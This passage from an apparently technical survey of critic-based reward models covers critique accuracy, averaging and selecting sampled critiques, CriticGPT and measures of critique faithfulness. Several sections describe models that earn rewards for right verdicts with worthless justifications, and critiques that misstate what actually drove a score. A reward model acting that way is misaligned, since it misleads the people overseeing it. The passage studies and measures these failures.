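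The ranking of the critics holds even less well on PandaLM, a separate test set of 762 prompts with human labels. All six critics raised accuracy above the Llama 2 base model's 25 per cent, and the weakest raised it to 40 per cent, compared with 38 for Command R+. With Command R as the base model, all six lowered accuracy from 63 per cent to between 51 and 55, and GPT-4 Turbo lowered it the most.

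A mediocre critic also helps less as the number of preference labels grows. Starting from the 35B base model, Ye and colleagues compared reward models trained with and without Command R+ critiques on up to 200,000 pairs. The critiques helped most on the smaller datasets, and by 200,000 pairs the two models had nearly the same accuracy. Ye and colleagues equate one pair with high-quality critiques to about 40 ordinary pairs, but this figure holds only for GPT-4 Turbo, whose critiques on 5,000 pairs beat 200,000 pairs without any. By their estimates, 5,000 pairs with Command R+ critiques matched about 90,000 without critiques (18 to one), and 5,000 with Command R critiques matched 62,000 (about 12 to one).

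In an early trial, they also trained on a small number of human critiques and found slightly higher accuracy than with GPT-4 Turbo's. They give no figures, but the result lends some support to *MM-RLHF* from a text-only setting.

### Critique accuracy beside reward accuracy

If the critic limits the whole model, reward models with more accurate critiques should also pick the preferred response more often. Yu and colleagues measured both kinds of accuracy for Critic-RM and their reimplementation of CLoud. They tested the critiques on CriticBench, a collection of reasoning tasks in mathematics, code, common sense, symbolic problems and algorithms. Its critique score is an F1, which combines the share of the critic's objections that are right with the share of actual errors it catches. A second score measures how often another model, here Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reaches the right answer when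 given the critique.

| Model | Critique accuracy (F1) | Accuracy after correction | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLoud | 81.9 | 69.6 | 87.6 |
| Critic-RM, ranked critiques | 87.9 | 73.9 | 90.5 |
| Critic-RM, summarised critiques | 88.3 | 74.3 | 89.6 |

CLoud is lowest in every column, as the bottleneck claim predicts. But of the two Critic-RM variants, the summary variant wrote slightly better critiques by both measures and was slightly less accurate as a reward model.

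Differences of 0.3 and 0.9 points might be chance. But the reversal is harder to dismiss as a difference in subject matter, because it also appears when the subjects are the same. On mathematics and code, the summary variant's critiques scored 96.1 and 89.4, compared with 95.5 and 88.9 for the ranking variant. In the Reasoning category of RewardBench, which consists of these two subjects, the summary variant scored 88.9 and the ranking variant 90.6.

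CLoud shows that an accurate critic may add little when the scalar model is already good. Its critiques had F1 scores of 90.4 on mathematics and 82.9 on code, yet on Reasoning it was 0.4 points below the scalar model's 88.0. In the error model, with a baseline of 88 per cent and the other numbers unchanged, the critic has to be sound on 85 per cent of pairs to match the baseline. The comparison is only approximate, because F1 on single solutions isn't the same quantity as q, but it suggests why a critic this accurate could fail to help.

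The prompted judges in the same paper depart further from a strict ordering by critique accuracy. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had a critique accuracy of 87.0, close to Critic-RM's, but scored only 84.1 on RewardBench. GPT-4 had a lower critique accuracy, 78.8, but scored 86.0 on RewardBench. A system can therefore write more accurate critiques than another and still compare responses less well, so the step from critique to verdict must also limit accuracy.

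CriticBench also covers only tasks with right and wrong answers, whereas RewardBench includes chat and safety. CLoud and Critic-RM differ in the training data for their critiques, their training schedules and their filtering. Any of these differences might have affected the reward head as well as the critic, and three models are too few to separate the effects.

A better test would need to measure a critique's soundness independently of its verdict. One could start with the method in *EnGRICH*, where a language model splits a critique into separate claims, each with a supporting quotation, so that each can be compared with the claims human critics made. The model doesn't receive the human critiques or the correct choice, so it can't improve a critique because it reached the right verdict. It must also keep vague praise and unsupported assertions, since dropping them would make the critique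 look sounder. One could then check whether reward accuracy rises with the share of sound claims, even among critiques that favour the same response.

### Corrupting and swapping critiques

Another approach is to damage the critiques deliberately and measure how far accuracy falls. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024) ran a similar test on a different kind of critic, a language model that gives extra rewards to individual tokens while another model learns to avoid toxic text. As a control, the extra rewards went to random tokens, in about the same proportion as the critic had rewarded. These random rewards didn't improve learning, so the benefit depended on which tokens the critic chose. This result may not carry over to critic-based reward models, because a reward head can discount a critique, whereas a token reward acts on training directly.

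*Judging in Latent Space* (2026) has a more suitable design for reasoning that precedes a verdict. Its judge is generative but reasons in internal vectors instead of words. The experiment uses 398 response pairs and three versions of the judging criteria: the original, a paraphrase, and a version with one criterion changed so that it should favour a particular response. The judge reasons under each version. The experimenters then insert each chain of reasoning into a fresh prompt that always contains the original criteria, and measure how much the judge's preference shifts towards the favoured response. Since the visible prompt is identical each time, any shift must come from the reasoning, and the paraphrase shows how much shift a change of wording alone causes.

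The same design would work for a critic-based reward model, but the only published test that replaces the critiques given to a reward head seems to be the one in *MM-RLHF*, which uses human critiques. A developer could run another test without any training by keeping the prompt and both responses fixed and swapping the two critiques. Most of the reward head's preferences would reverse if it relied entirely on the critiques, and none would change if it ignored them.

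Giving the model critiques from unrelated prompts would measure its accuracy when critiques are useless, and adding one false claim to each critique would measure its accuracy when they mislead. Either figure could replace the 60 per cent assumed in the error model. Another test would supply human critiques for a growing, randomly chosen share of the test pairs. The error model predicts that accuracy rises linearly with that share, so the MM-RLHF model should score about 89 per cent with human critiques on half of the pairs, midway between its 85 per cent with none and 93 per cent with all.

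## Whether sampling several critiques helps

A developer can sample several critiques of a response and average their scores, even without improving the critic. The critic samples its words at random, so one critique may miss an error that another points out, and averaging reduces the effect of a single bad critique. This raised accuracy in some published tests of critic-based reward models but not in others.

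### Averaging over critiques

The critic writes m critiques of the same response, the reward head computes a score from each, and the model outputs the average:

$$\bar r(x,y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r(x,y,c_i), \qquad c_i \sim p(c \mid x,y)$$

Ankner and colleagues call sampling several critiques "self-consistency", after a method in which a language model solves a problem several times and gives the most common answer.

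Averaging can remove only one kind of error. Split the score from critique i into three parts:

$$r(x,y,c_i) = t + b + e_i$$

Here t is the score that the response deserves. The bias b is the error that remains on average over all the critiques the critic could write, and eᵢ is the random error of this particular critique. If the random errors have variance s², the expected squared error of the averaged score is

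$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{m}$$

Suppose the wrong answer −1 to the maths problem deserves a score of 0. The critic never notices the sign error, so its scores average 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.4. With one critique, the expected squared error is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. Averaging the scores from 16 critiques reduces it to 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. The variance shrinks by a factor of 16, but the bias doesn't change, so no number of critiques will bring the expected squared error below 0.09.

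A bias that raises every score equally does not affect preference accuracy, which depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores. Suppose this gap varies from one pair of critiques to the next, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the right response leads by 0.5 on average, the model ranks the pair correctly 69 per cent of the time with one critique per response, 84 per cent when it averages the scores from four, and 98 per cent with 16. But if the critic usually misses the fault and the right response trails by 0.5 on average, accuracy falls from 31 per cent with one critique to 16 per cent with four and 2 per cent with 16, because averaging reduces the random variation that sometimes put the right response ahead.

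### Small gains and one loss

Ankner and colleagues used CLoud to sample up to 16 critiques of each response at a temperature of 0.5. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely token. On RewardBench, averaging the scores helped only in the Reasoning category, by up to 0.70 percentage points for the 8B model and 0.49 for the 70B one. Even the larger gain adds less than 0.2 points to the average over the four categories. Averaging also didn't improve best-of-N results.

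They then split the Reasoning results of the 8B model by the number of steps in the responses. Accuracy improved consistently with more critiques only for pairs with one or two steps, and for longer responses it fell after eight critiques. But they estimated the number of steps by counting sentences. This is a crude measure for maths, where one sentence can contain several steps of algebra, and even cruder for code.

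Yu and colleagues sampled 32 critiques at a temperature of 0.95 and found larger gains. The table shows the change in RewardBench accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a single critique.

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLoud, retrained | 0.0 | −0.4 | +1.7 | +2.5 | +0.9 |
| Critic-RM, summarised critiques | −0.5 | 0.0 | +2.7 | +1.4 | +0.9 |
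| Critic-RM, ranked critiques | −0.3 | +0.4 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +0.5 |

Critic-RM's average rose from 89.6 to 90.5 per cent with summarised critiques and from 90.5 to 91.0 with ranked ones. The losses in the Chat category are negligible. Judging from the results for its individual test sets, the summary variant lost two of 358 pairs and the ranking variant lost one.

Although the overall score on Chat Hard was unchanged, the summary variant fell from 81.5 to 77.2 per cent on one set of trick questions and rose from 64.2 to 67.2 per cent on another. This would be expected if averaging made the critic's usual opinion more decisive, whether right or wrong, but each change comes from only about four pairs.

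These gains required generating 32 times as many tokens. Yu and colleagues suggest that developers with limited computation reserve the extra critiques for tasks that need a lot of reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues found that the MM-RLHF reward model got worse when they sampled several critiques of each response at a lower temperature and averaged the scores. They don't report the size of the decline. They attribute it to an occasional inaccurate critique among the samples, and add that the critic was already fairly accurate, so extra critiques could improve the scores only a little.

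### What could explain the disagreement

The explanation from Zhang and colleagues is incomplete, because averaging should reduce the effect of occasional errors. An occasional bad critique can outweigh the others only if it changes the score by a large amount. Suppose seven pairs of critiques put the right response ahead by 0.2 and an eighth puts it behind by 2.0. The average gap is then −0.075, so the model picks the wrong response even though seven of the eight comparisons were correct.

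The MM-RLHF model could be prone to this because teacher forcing may have made its reward head rely too heavily on critiques. Taking the median instead of the mean would be an easy test, since the median gap in the example is 0.2, but Zhang and colleagues don't report trying it.

Another possibility is that the critic made the same errors in every sample. If it misreads an image, it may do so each time. Zhang and colleagues observed something similar when they used small multimodal models to answer questions instead of judging answers. On some difficult multiple-choice questions, all the samples (up to eight per question) were wrong.

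Shared errors could also produce the decline that Ankner and colleagues found on longer solutions. Suppose the model always ranks the easiest 85 per cent of pairs correctly, and on the other 15 per cent the right response trails by 0.25 on average. With one critique per response, the model gets 40 per cent of the hard pairs right, for a total of 91 per cent. With 16 critiques, it gets 16 per cent of them right, and the total falls to 87 per cent. A long solution gives the critic more places to overlook a mistake, so the critic's usual judgement is more likely to be wrong. Extra critiques also don't supply the serial computation a long proof needs, because each one starts from the beginning and can't build on the others.

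If a reward head's score barely depends on the critique, averaging over several critiques would gain little. Liu and colleagues, at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, found signs of this when they retrained CLoud with Gemma-2-27B as the base model. Averaging eight samples raised its accuracy by only 0.3 points. They attribute this to the scores hardly varying, even though the critiques varied a lot. That explanation would fit the small gains that Ankner and colleagues reported. It fits less well with the 2.5 points that the retrained CLoud gained on Safety in the tests by Yu and colleagues, but their higher temperature may have produced more varied scores.

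The size of the gain from averaging also depends on the baseline. Sampling at random tends to produce worse critiques than always choosing the most likely token, so averaging may first have to make up for that loss. Zhang and colleagues would have seen a decline if they had compared a few sampled critiques with a single one built from the most likely tokens.

None of these explanations has been tested directly. A useful experiment would sample many critiques of each response from one trained model and record, for each pair of responses, how often the resulting scores favour the right one. Averaging should improve accuracy on pairs where the scores usually favour the right response and reduce it on the rest. Repeating this at several temperatures would show whether the teams' different settings matter.

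### Selecting critiques before averaging

Averaging gives a careless critique the same weight as a careful one. Liu and colleagues trained a second model to discard the worst critiques. Their generative model, DeepSeek-GRM, first writes the principles it will judge by, then scores all the responses in a single critique. Without this filter, plain voting adds up each response's scores over all the samples, which ranks the responses in the same order as averaging.

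The second model, called a meta reward model, is a scalar model that estimates whether a critique's marks are correct. Its training labels record whether the marks rank the preferred response first, so a critique that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason counts as correct. To score responses, the system keeps the half of the critiques with the highest estimates and adds up their marks.

Selecting the best critiques can help even when averaging them all does not. Suppose the critic finds the sign error in 30 per cent of its critiques. With eight critiques, the chance that at least one mentions the error is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94 per cent. On average, 2.4 of the eight mention it, so if a perfect selector keeps the best four, about 60 per cent of those will mention it. If the critic never finds the error, neither selection nor averaging helps.

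The table shows average percentage accuracy over four sets of benchmark results. Every model starts from Gemma-2-27B. The first column of results is for critiques generated by choosing the most likely token at each step.

| Model | Most likely text | 1 sample | 8 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that compares two responses | 67.8 | 67.0 | 67.6 | – |
| CLoud, retrained | 68.7 | 68.5 | 68.8 | – |
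| DeepSeek-GRM, plain voting | 69.9 | 67.9 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, selected critiques | – | – | 72.0 | 72.8 |

Selection beats plain voting by 1.4 points with eight critiques and by 1.8 with 32. Eight critiques with selection also beat 32 without it. Keeping only the best of 32 critiques gave 71.5 per cent, while keeping the best eight gave 72.7, so the meta reward model is better at discarding bad critiques than at identifying the best one.

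Liu and colleagues report that plain voting over 32 samples gains 3.1 points over one random sample, but the gain is only 1.1 points over the most likely critique, which takes the same compute as one sample. For the judge that compares two responses, voting over eight samples does not make up for the accuracy lost by sampling at random. Weighting its votes by the probability of the verdict token, which needs no second model, raised its accuracy from 67.6 to 68.1.

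Some of DeepSeek-GRM's gain from voting probably comes from breaking ties between its whole-number marks. *CE-RM* (2026), which trains a generative model to mark each response separately, also averages two or four scores and credits this with reducing ties. A reward head's scores rarely tie, so a critic-based model should gain less from averaging than these generative models do.

It is also unclear how the meta reward model achieves its gain. It might select critiques for their quality, or it might in effect score the responses itself and keep the critiques that agree. The results offer some support for the second explanation. Selection added most, 2.8 points, on a benchmark of tasks with checkable answers, where a scalar model trained on compatible data was much stronger than DeepSeek-GRM. The scalar model scored 66.7 per cent there, while DeepSeek-GRM reached 63.2 with 32 critiques and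 selection. But selection also helped on RewardBench, where the scalar model was weaker, so the meta reward model probably does more than add a scalar model's score.

Liu and colleagues generate the samples in parallel, so eight samples add little waiting time, but the meta reward model also has to process each one. They report that plain voting with 32 samples made the 27B model about as accurate on RewardBench as a version with 671 billion parameters. That comparison favours the smaller model, since only the smaller model received reinforcement learning. The larger model is also a mixture of experts, which uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, so generating one critique with it may take less computation than generating 32 with the smaller model.

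One method in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) generates several critiques of a video caption, uses a reward model trained on critique quality to choose the best, and revises the caption once. This avoids having to write a revision for every critique.

### Varying the criteria or the critic

Some biases become random errors if the developer changes the conditions between samples. Liu and colleagues shuffle the responses before each sample, so a preference for the first response no longer favours the same one each time. Using new criteria in each sample may do the same for a blind spot, because a critic that overlooks arithmetic under one set of criteria may check it under another. *CE-RM* finds that four sets of criteria and two evaluations worked best among training setups with a similar number of samples, and concludes that improving the criteria matters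 more than repeating the evaluation.

A developer could also combine critiques from different language models, but these often make the same mistakes. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much evidence as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measures an average correlation of 0.21 among ten language-model judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. Among the most accurate judges the correlation was 0.56, and at that level ten judges would be worth only 1.7. Mixing these judges with open-weight models gave the most accurate majority vote of the combinations tested.

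*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found less benefit from using several judges. Its panels did not meaningfully outperform their best single member, and adding judges beyond the fifth barely helped. Giving more accurate judges more weight closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

Both papers study verdicts from separate judges, so their figures don't directly apply to critiques scored by a single reward head. Ye and colleagues collected critiques from six language models, which would have suited a test of mixed critics, but they didn't combine the critiques.

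## What the critique tells a human reader

Developers can average or filter critiques to improve the score, but they can also read a critique, check it and pass it on to another model. A critique's value to a reader depends on whether it is accurate and whether it affected the score.

### Reading, disputing and correcting a score

A critique such as CLoud's of the wrong answer −1 lets a developer see which claims the critic accepted and which faults it missed.

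Reading many critiques together can reveal systematic errors. Suppose a reward model ranks 200 test pairs wrongly, and in 70 of them the critique praises the worse response for being thorough. The model probably favours long answers, and the developer can add training pairs in which the shorter response is better. With a scalar model, the developer would have to suspect this bias first and then test for it. But critiques reveal only the biases that appear in their text. If the reward head favours bullet points and the critiques never mention formatting, reading them won't reveal that bias.

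A critique also makes a score easier to dispute than a bare 0.4, because a reader can check its claims. For example, anyone with the source text can check the claim that a summary gets a story's setting wrong. If the claim is false, the developer can correct the critique and have the reward head score the response again, since the head accepts any text in the critique's place. *MM-RLHF* made this kind of replacement in its test with human critiques.

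Some critiques are organised to make such checks easier. *MuseCritic* (Zhuang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that critiques complete songs in five labelled parts: coherence, memorability, vocal phrasing, structure and musicality. The reward head then gives the song a score from 1 to 5 for each part. A listener who disagrees with the score for structure knows which part of the critique to check.

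### Revising a response with its critique

A model can also use the critique to correct the response. In the CriticBench correction test by Yu and colleagues, one small model corrected answers using critiques from different critics. The table shows the percentage it got right.

| Source of the critiques | All tasks | Mathematics | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, untrained | 67.0 | 57.3 | 59.3 |
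| CLoud, retrained | 69.6 | 68.5 | 50.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 72.0 | 63.4 | 63.8 |
| Critic-RM, ranked critiques | 73.9 | 71.8 | 57.4 |
| Critic-RM, summarised critiques | 74.3 | 72.5 | 57.0 |

Critic-RM's critiques led to right answers 4.3 to 4.8 percentage points more often than CLoud's. The gains of 2.5 to 3.2 per cent in the paper's abstract are relative to the critiques from the 405B model.

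Most of Critic-RM's improvement over its base model came from mathematics, where accuracy rose by about 15 points. Accuracy on common sense fell by about 2 points, even though the trained critic judged commonsense answers more accurately than the base model (an F1 of about 75 against 66). So a critic can get better at recognising wrong answers without becoming more helpful to the model that corrects them.

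These results compare critics with one another, so they don't show how many answers the small model would have corrected without a critique. *EnGRICH* compares revised answers with the originals, which shows whether revision helps overall, but a second attempt might help even with a useless critique. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) warns that a generic critique can get credit for an unrelated improvement, while a good critique gets none if the revising model fails to follow it. Its score therefore also depends on whether the revision followed the critique and improved the aspect that the critique addressed.

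### True, complete and connected to the score

A true critique can still be incomplete. The response with the answer −1 sets up its equation correctly, but a reader told only this would probably think the answer was right. A critique that identified the sign error would be much better, but it still might not explain the score, which the reward head could have lowered because of the response's layout.

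A critique can fail to reflect the basis for the score because the reward head also has access to the response, and neither term of the joint loss rewards agreement between the critique and the score. A model can do well on both terms while writing critiques about accuracy and scoring responses by length. Its critiques would still look plausible, since accuracy is a sensible thing to discuss and longer responses are often more accurate.

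### Invented bugs and missed ones

The conflict between truth and completeness was already clear in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), which introduced CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that writes critiques of code to help human reviewers. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, so that the code had known faults, and then rated several critiques of each program. A good critique had to catch the inserted bug and cover any other serious problems, without inventing bugs or listing nitpicks.

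CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. When the code contained naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of cases. But CriticGPT also reported far more nonexistent bugs and nitpicks than people did.

A critique with more claims is more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to contain a false claim. McAleese and colleagues adjusted this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques, adding a bonus to each one's score for every passage of code it commented on, and choosing the critique with the highest total. A larger bonus favoured longer critiques, which included more real problems but also more false ones. The researchers didn't know which balance would produce the best training data.

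Reviewers who started from a CriticGPT critique wrote more comprehensive critiques than reviewers working alone, and their critiques contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's own. They often deleted the model's comments but less often added new ones. Human readers are therefore a better safeguard against false critiques than against incomplete ones, which makes sense because they can check a false claim against the code but have to find a missed bug themselves.

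McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second reviewer examined the response along with the critique. In 24 per cent of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the response's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6 per cent of "flawless" responses. But the 24 per cent covers only responses that CriticGPT had already criticised, so part of the difference comes from how the responses were selected rather than from reviewers having critiques to read. Some reviewers may also have accepted criticisms they would have rejected after more thought.

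### Measuring the quality of a critique

Zhuang and colleagues measured the quality of MuseCritic's critiques directly by having three music experts review each of 100 critiques. At least two experts accepted 96, and all three accepted 82. The review criteria put factual accuracy first but also included depth and coverage of all five aspects, so the results don't measure accuracy separately from completeness.

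A cheaper method is to have a language model compare a critique with a human one, point by point. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, precision is the share of the model's points that also appear in the human critique, and recall is the share of the human's points that the model's critique covers. The final score, F1, combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

*EnGRICH* instead starts from a list of key points that a good critique should cover. It labels each one as matched (m), missing (u) or incorrect (e), and defines

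$$P = \frac{m}{m+e}, \qquad R = \frac{m}{m+u+e}$$

Suppose the human critique makes five points, which are also the five key points. The model's critique gets three right, misstates one and omits one. It also invents four unrelated faults. The EnGRICH measure gives a precision of 3/4, a recall of 3/5 and an F1 of 0.67. The invented faults don't affect these scores, because the measure labels only the key points. The other measure counts all eight points in the model's critique, so precision falls to 3/8 and F1 to 0.46. But F1 would also be 0.46 if the four extra faults were real and the human had not mentioned them, so this measure can penalise a critic for finding more than the human did.

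A related measure is the share of correct verdicts that have a bad justification, which *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls spurious correctness. In the paper's example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and a judge rightly prefers the more sympathetic reply, but only because it has bullet points. To detect such cases, Gemini-3-Pro extracts the decisive reasons from a reference critique and checks whether the judge's critique includes them. The table shows accuracy on HelpSteer3 and spurious correctness on three benchmarks, both as percentages, for six generative models.

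| Model | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Spurious, HelpSteer3 | Spurious, RewardBench 2 | Spurious, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 59.0 | 36.7 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 40.0 | 20.1 | 36.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, chat | 75.9 | 24.9 | 13.9 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 77.5 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 26.2 |
| GPT-5, chat | 77.5 | 20.5 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0 | 11.7 | 3.4 | 6.9 |

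All six models have nearly the same accuracy on HelpSteer3, but the share of correct verdicts with a bad justification ranges from 12 to 59 per cent. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a reader can trust the critiques. Lai and colleagues conclude that models that reason at length before answering have lower rates of this spurious correctness. This holds for GPT-5, but DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse in its thinking mode on all three benchmarks.

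These rates probably overstate the problem. A critique counts as spurious if its reason differs from the reference, even when that reason is valid. For RewardBench 2 and PPE, Gemini-3-Pro also wrote the reference critiques, knowing only which response had won, so its reasons may differ from people's. Its own rates of 1.6 to 5.6 per cent, the lowest of any model tested, mean little because its critiques were compared with its own reasoning.

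*EnGRICH* uses a similar measure, the share of correct verdicts whose critique agrees with no more than half of the human's core argument. The share was 17 per cent for its 12B model, which suggests that most of the critiques were sound. But when GPT-5.5 compared the same model's critiques with human ones point by point, F1 was 19 per cent. The two results are compatible if the model's critiques usually include the main reason but share few other points with the human ones.

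*MM-CRITIC* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to grade critiques of answers to questions about images, comparing each with a reference critique whose mark was fixed at 8 out of 10. GPT-4.1 tended to give longer critiques higher marks. The Qwen2.5-VL models with 32 and 72 billion parameters both judged about 83 per cent of answers correctly, but the smaller model's critiques got an average mark of 8.2 and the larger model's 6.9. Critiques of mediocre answers got the lowest marks, possibly because the critic has to separate what is right from what is wrong. A general verdict is often enough for very good or very bad answers.

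### Testing whether the score depends on the critique

A critique can do well on all these measures without affecting the score. The simplest test is to delete the critique and see whether the score changes, but the reward head has never trained on responses without one, so the score may change just because the input is unfamiliar. Replacing the critique with one written for another response avoids this problem, though the new critique may contradict the response.

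Editing a single claim is more informative because it can show which part of the critique affected the score. Suppose a response scores 0.4 with a critique that mentions a sign error, and a competing response scores 1.0. If the developer removes the sentence about the error and the score rises to 1.2, the response now wins. If removing a comment about length doesn't change the score, the head wasn't using that comment. The developer also needs to paraphrase the sentence about the error, to check that rewording alone doesn't move the score.

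Even if no edit changes the score, the critique may still be a good guide to it. The network might detect the sign error while processing the response, lower the score for that reason, and separately write a critique that mentions it. To test this, the developer has to edit the response. Let y be the response with the error and y′ the same response with the error repaired, and let c and c′ be the critiques that the model writes for them. The change in score has two parts:

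$$r(x,y',c') - r(x,y,c) = \underbrace{r(x,y',c) - r(x,y,c)}_{\text{directly from the response}} + \underbrace{r(x,y',c') - r(x,y',c)}_{\text{through the critique}}$$

Suppose the original response scores 0.4, and the repaired response scores 0.7 with the old critique and 1.2 with the new one. The repair then raised the score by 0.8, 0.3 directly and 0.5 through the critique. If all 0.8 had come directly from the response, the critique would have had no effect, but it would still have identified a fault that lowered the score. If repairing the fault didn't change the score, the critique would have misled its reader. The split can depend on which text the developer changes first, so it is worth calculating both ways.

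Besides the test with human critiques in *MM-RLHF*, at least one other study has replaced the critiques given to a reward head. Zhuang and colleagues randomly reassigned MuseCritic's critiques among 200 test songs, five times. The scores then agreed less with human experts' scores on all five aspects. Agreement also fell when the reward head received the right critique without the audio, so the head was using both the song and the critique.

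But a score can depend on the critique without ranking responses any better. Zhuang and colleagues trained a version without critiques, and its mean squared error was more than twice as large (0.50 against 0.23). Yet it ranked the songs equally well, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.72 for both versions. Its scores were bunched in a narrow, high range, but their linear correlation with the experts' scores was nearly the same, so rescaling them would remove most of the extra error.

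Relying too much on the critique can also do harm. Zhuang and colleagues trained another version of the reward head on critiques by Gemini-3-Pro, which was given the experts' scores before writing them. The head could infer the right score from these critiques, but in use it received MuseCritic's own, less reliable ones, and its average τ fell to 0.57. The experiment directly compares teacher forcing with on-policy training on a task other than judging text, and as in CLoud, teacher forcing did worse.

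*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) reports a related test on language models that give written verdicts on whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. When a model rejected a patient, the researchers edited the medical record so that the model's stated reasons no longer applied. The models changed their decision in only 49 to 65 per cent of cases. In the rest, either the stated reasons hadn't determined the decision or the model had further reasons that it didn't mention. A language model checked the edited records and may have let some faulty ones through.

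Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, changed irrelevant information instead. Five small language models compared two paraphrases of the same summary, with labels that attributed one to a language model and the other to an older method. The researchers then switched the labels. When the verdict stayed the same, two judges' explanations often matched the false labels (about 43 per cent of the time for Mistral-7B), while the other three judges' explanations rarely did. The researchers also report that the wording of the explanations changed drastically, but their distances of 0.75 or more would mean a cosine similarity of −0.5 or below, which is hard to believe for two explanations of the same comparison. These judges also gave their verdict before the explanation, whereas a critic-based reward model writes its critique first.

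Tapwal and colleagues tried to make the verdict depend on the explanation. Their judge first writes notes with supporting quotations, then must base its marks on those notes alone. When the researchers revealed the true labels, judges using this method changed their verdict 5 to 22 per cent of the time, compared with 76 to 85 per cent for ordinary judges. Part of the difference comes from ties, since without the labels these judges rated 82 per cent or more of the pairs as equal. The equivalent for a critic-based reward model would be to hide the response from the reward head, but the head could then no longer correct for a bad critique.

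## Rewarding good critiques as well as correct verdicts

CLoud and Critic-RM learn to write critiques by imitating examples. Most recent generative reward models instead learn by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if their verdict matches the preference label and 0 if it doesn't. This is called outcome supervision because the reward depends only on the final verdict. With two possible verdicts, a useless critique is followed by the correct verdict half the time by chance, and training then makes that critique more likely. In 2026, several teams added a reward for the critique itself, which is called process supervision.

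### How a worthless critique earns a reward

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, give an example in which a user asks for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. A human expert preferred the second of two responses because the first exceeds the limit, never names the product and uses hashtags. The expert also noted that the second leaves out the idea of playing in advance, which the user had asked for.

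OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini made the same choice as the expert. o3 identified three of the expert's four points, including the excess length. o3-mini identified none. It praised the second response for its emoji, its clear labels and a heading that describes the advertisements as under 100 characters, but it didn't check their length. Outcome supervision would give both assessments the same reward.

Most of these teams train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of assessments of the same response pair, and training makes those with rewards above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose four of eight assessments have sound critiques and the right verdict, and the other four have worthless critiques followed by guesses, two of which are right. The average reward is 0.75, so all six assessments with the right verdict become more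 likely, including the two lucky guesses.

The two wrong guesses become less likely, so sound critiques still earn more reward over many pairs. But a model can often do better than guessing by relying on length or formatting. If these cues identify the preferred response nearly as often as careful checking does, outcome supervision barely encourages checking.

Mathematics has less of this problem because a wrong method rarely leads to the right number. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* finds that very few right answers to a set of maths problems came with invalid reasoning. It then runs the same test on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset whose annotators explained their choices. Gemini-2.5-Pro gave flawed critiques with 26 per cent of its right verdicts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 34 per cent, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters with 44 per cent. Wrong verdicts almost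 always came with flawed critiques.

Outcome supervision can also make critiques worse than they were before training. Wang and colleagues found that the share of human reasons matched by a model's own reasons fell from 25 to 21 per cent on HelpSteer3 and from 24 to 17 per cent on creative writing. The share of the model's reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18 to 62 per cent. They call right verdicts for wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but that term usually refers to a model hiding its goals from its developers, which is not involved here.

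Lai and colleagues found a similar decline in Qwen3-14B. On HelpSteer3, outcome supervision raised the model's accuracy from 74.1 to 75.5 per cent, but the share of correct verdicts with a bad justification rose from 40.0 to 46.9 per cent. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, that share fell slightly, from 45.8 to 44.6 per cent, so the decline isn't inevitable.

### Comparing critiques with human reasons

To reward good critiques, developers need an automatic way to recognise them. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tests several methods on 49 hand-labelled critiques. When asked directly whether a critique was correct, Gemini-2.5-Pro matched the human label 73 per cent of the time, and the cheaper GPT-5-mini did so 49 per cent of the time. When the models instead compared the critique's main arguments with those of a human critique, agreement rose to 92 and 86 per cent respectively.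 The paper's training method, RM-NLHF, uses GPT-5-mini for this comparison and counts a critique as good if the F1 score between the two sets of arguments exceeds 0.5.

Wang and colleagues compare individual reasons. GPT-5 first splits each human explanation into separate points. The reward model lists its own reasons in order of importance, and another language model matches the two lists one to one, so a single vague reason can't match several human ones. The score is the average precision:

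$$AP = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k} P_k\, I_k$$

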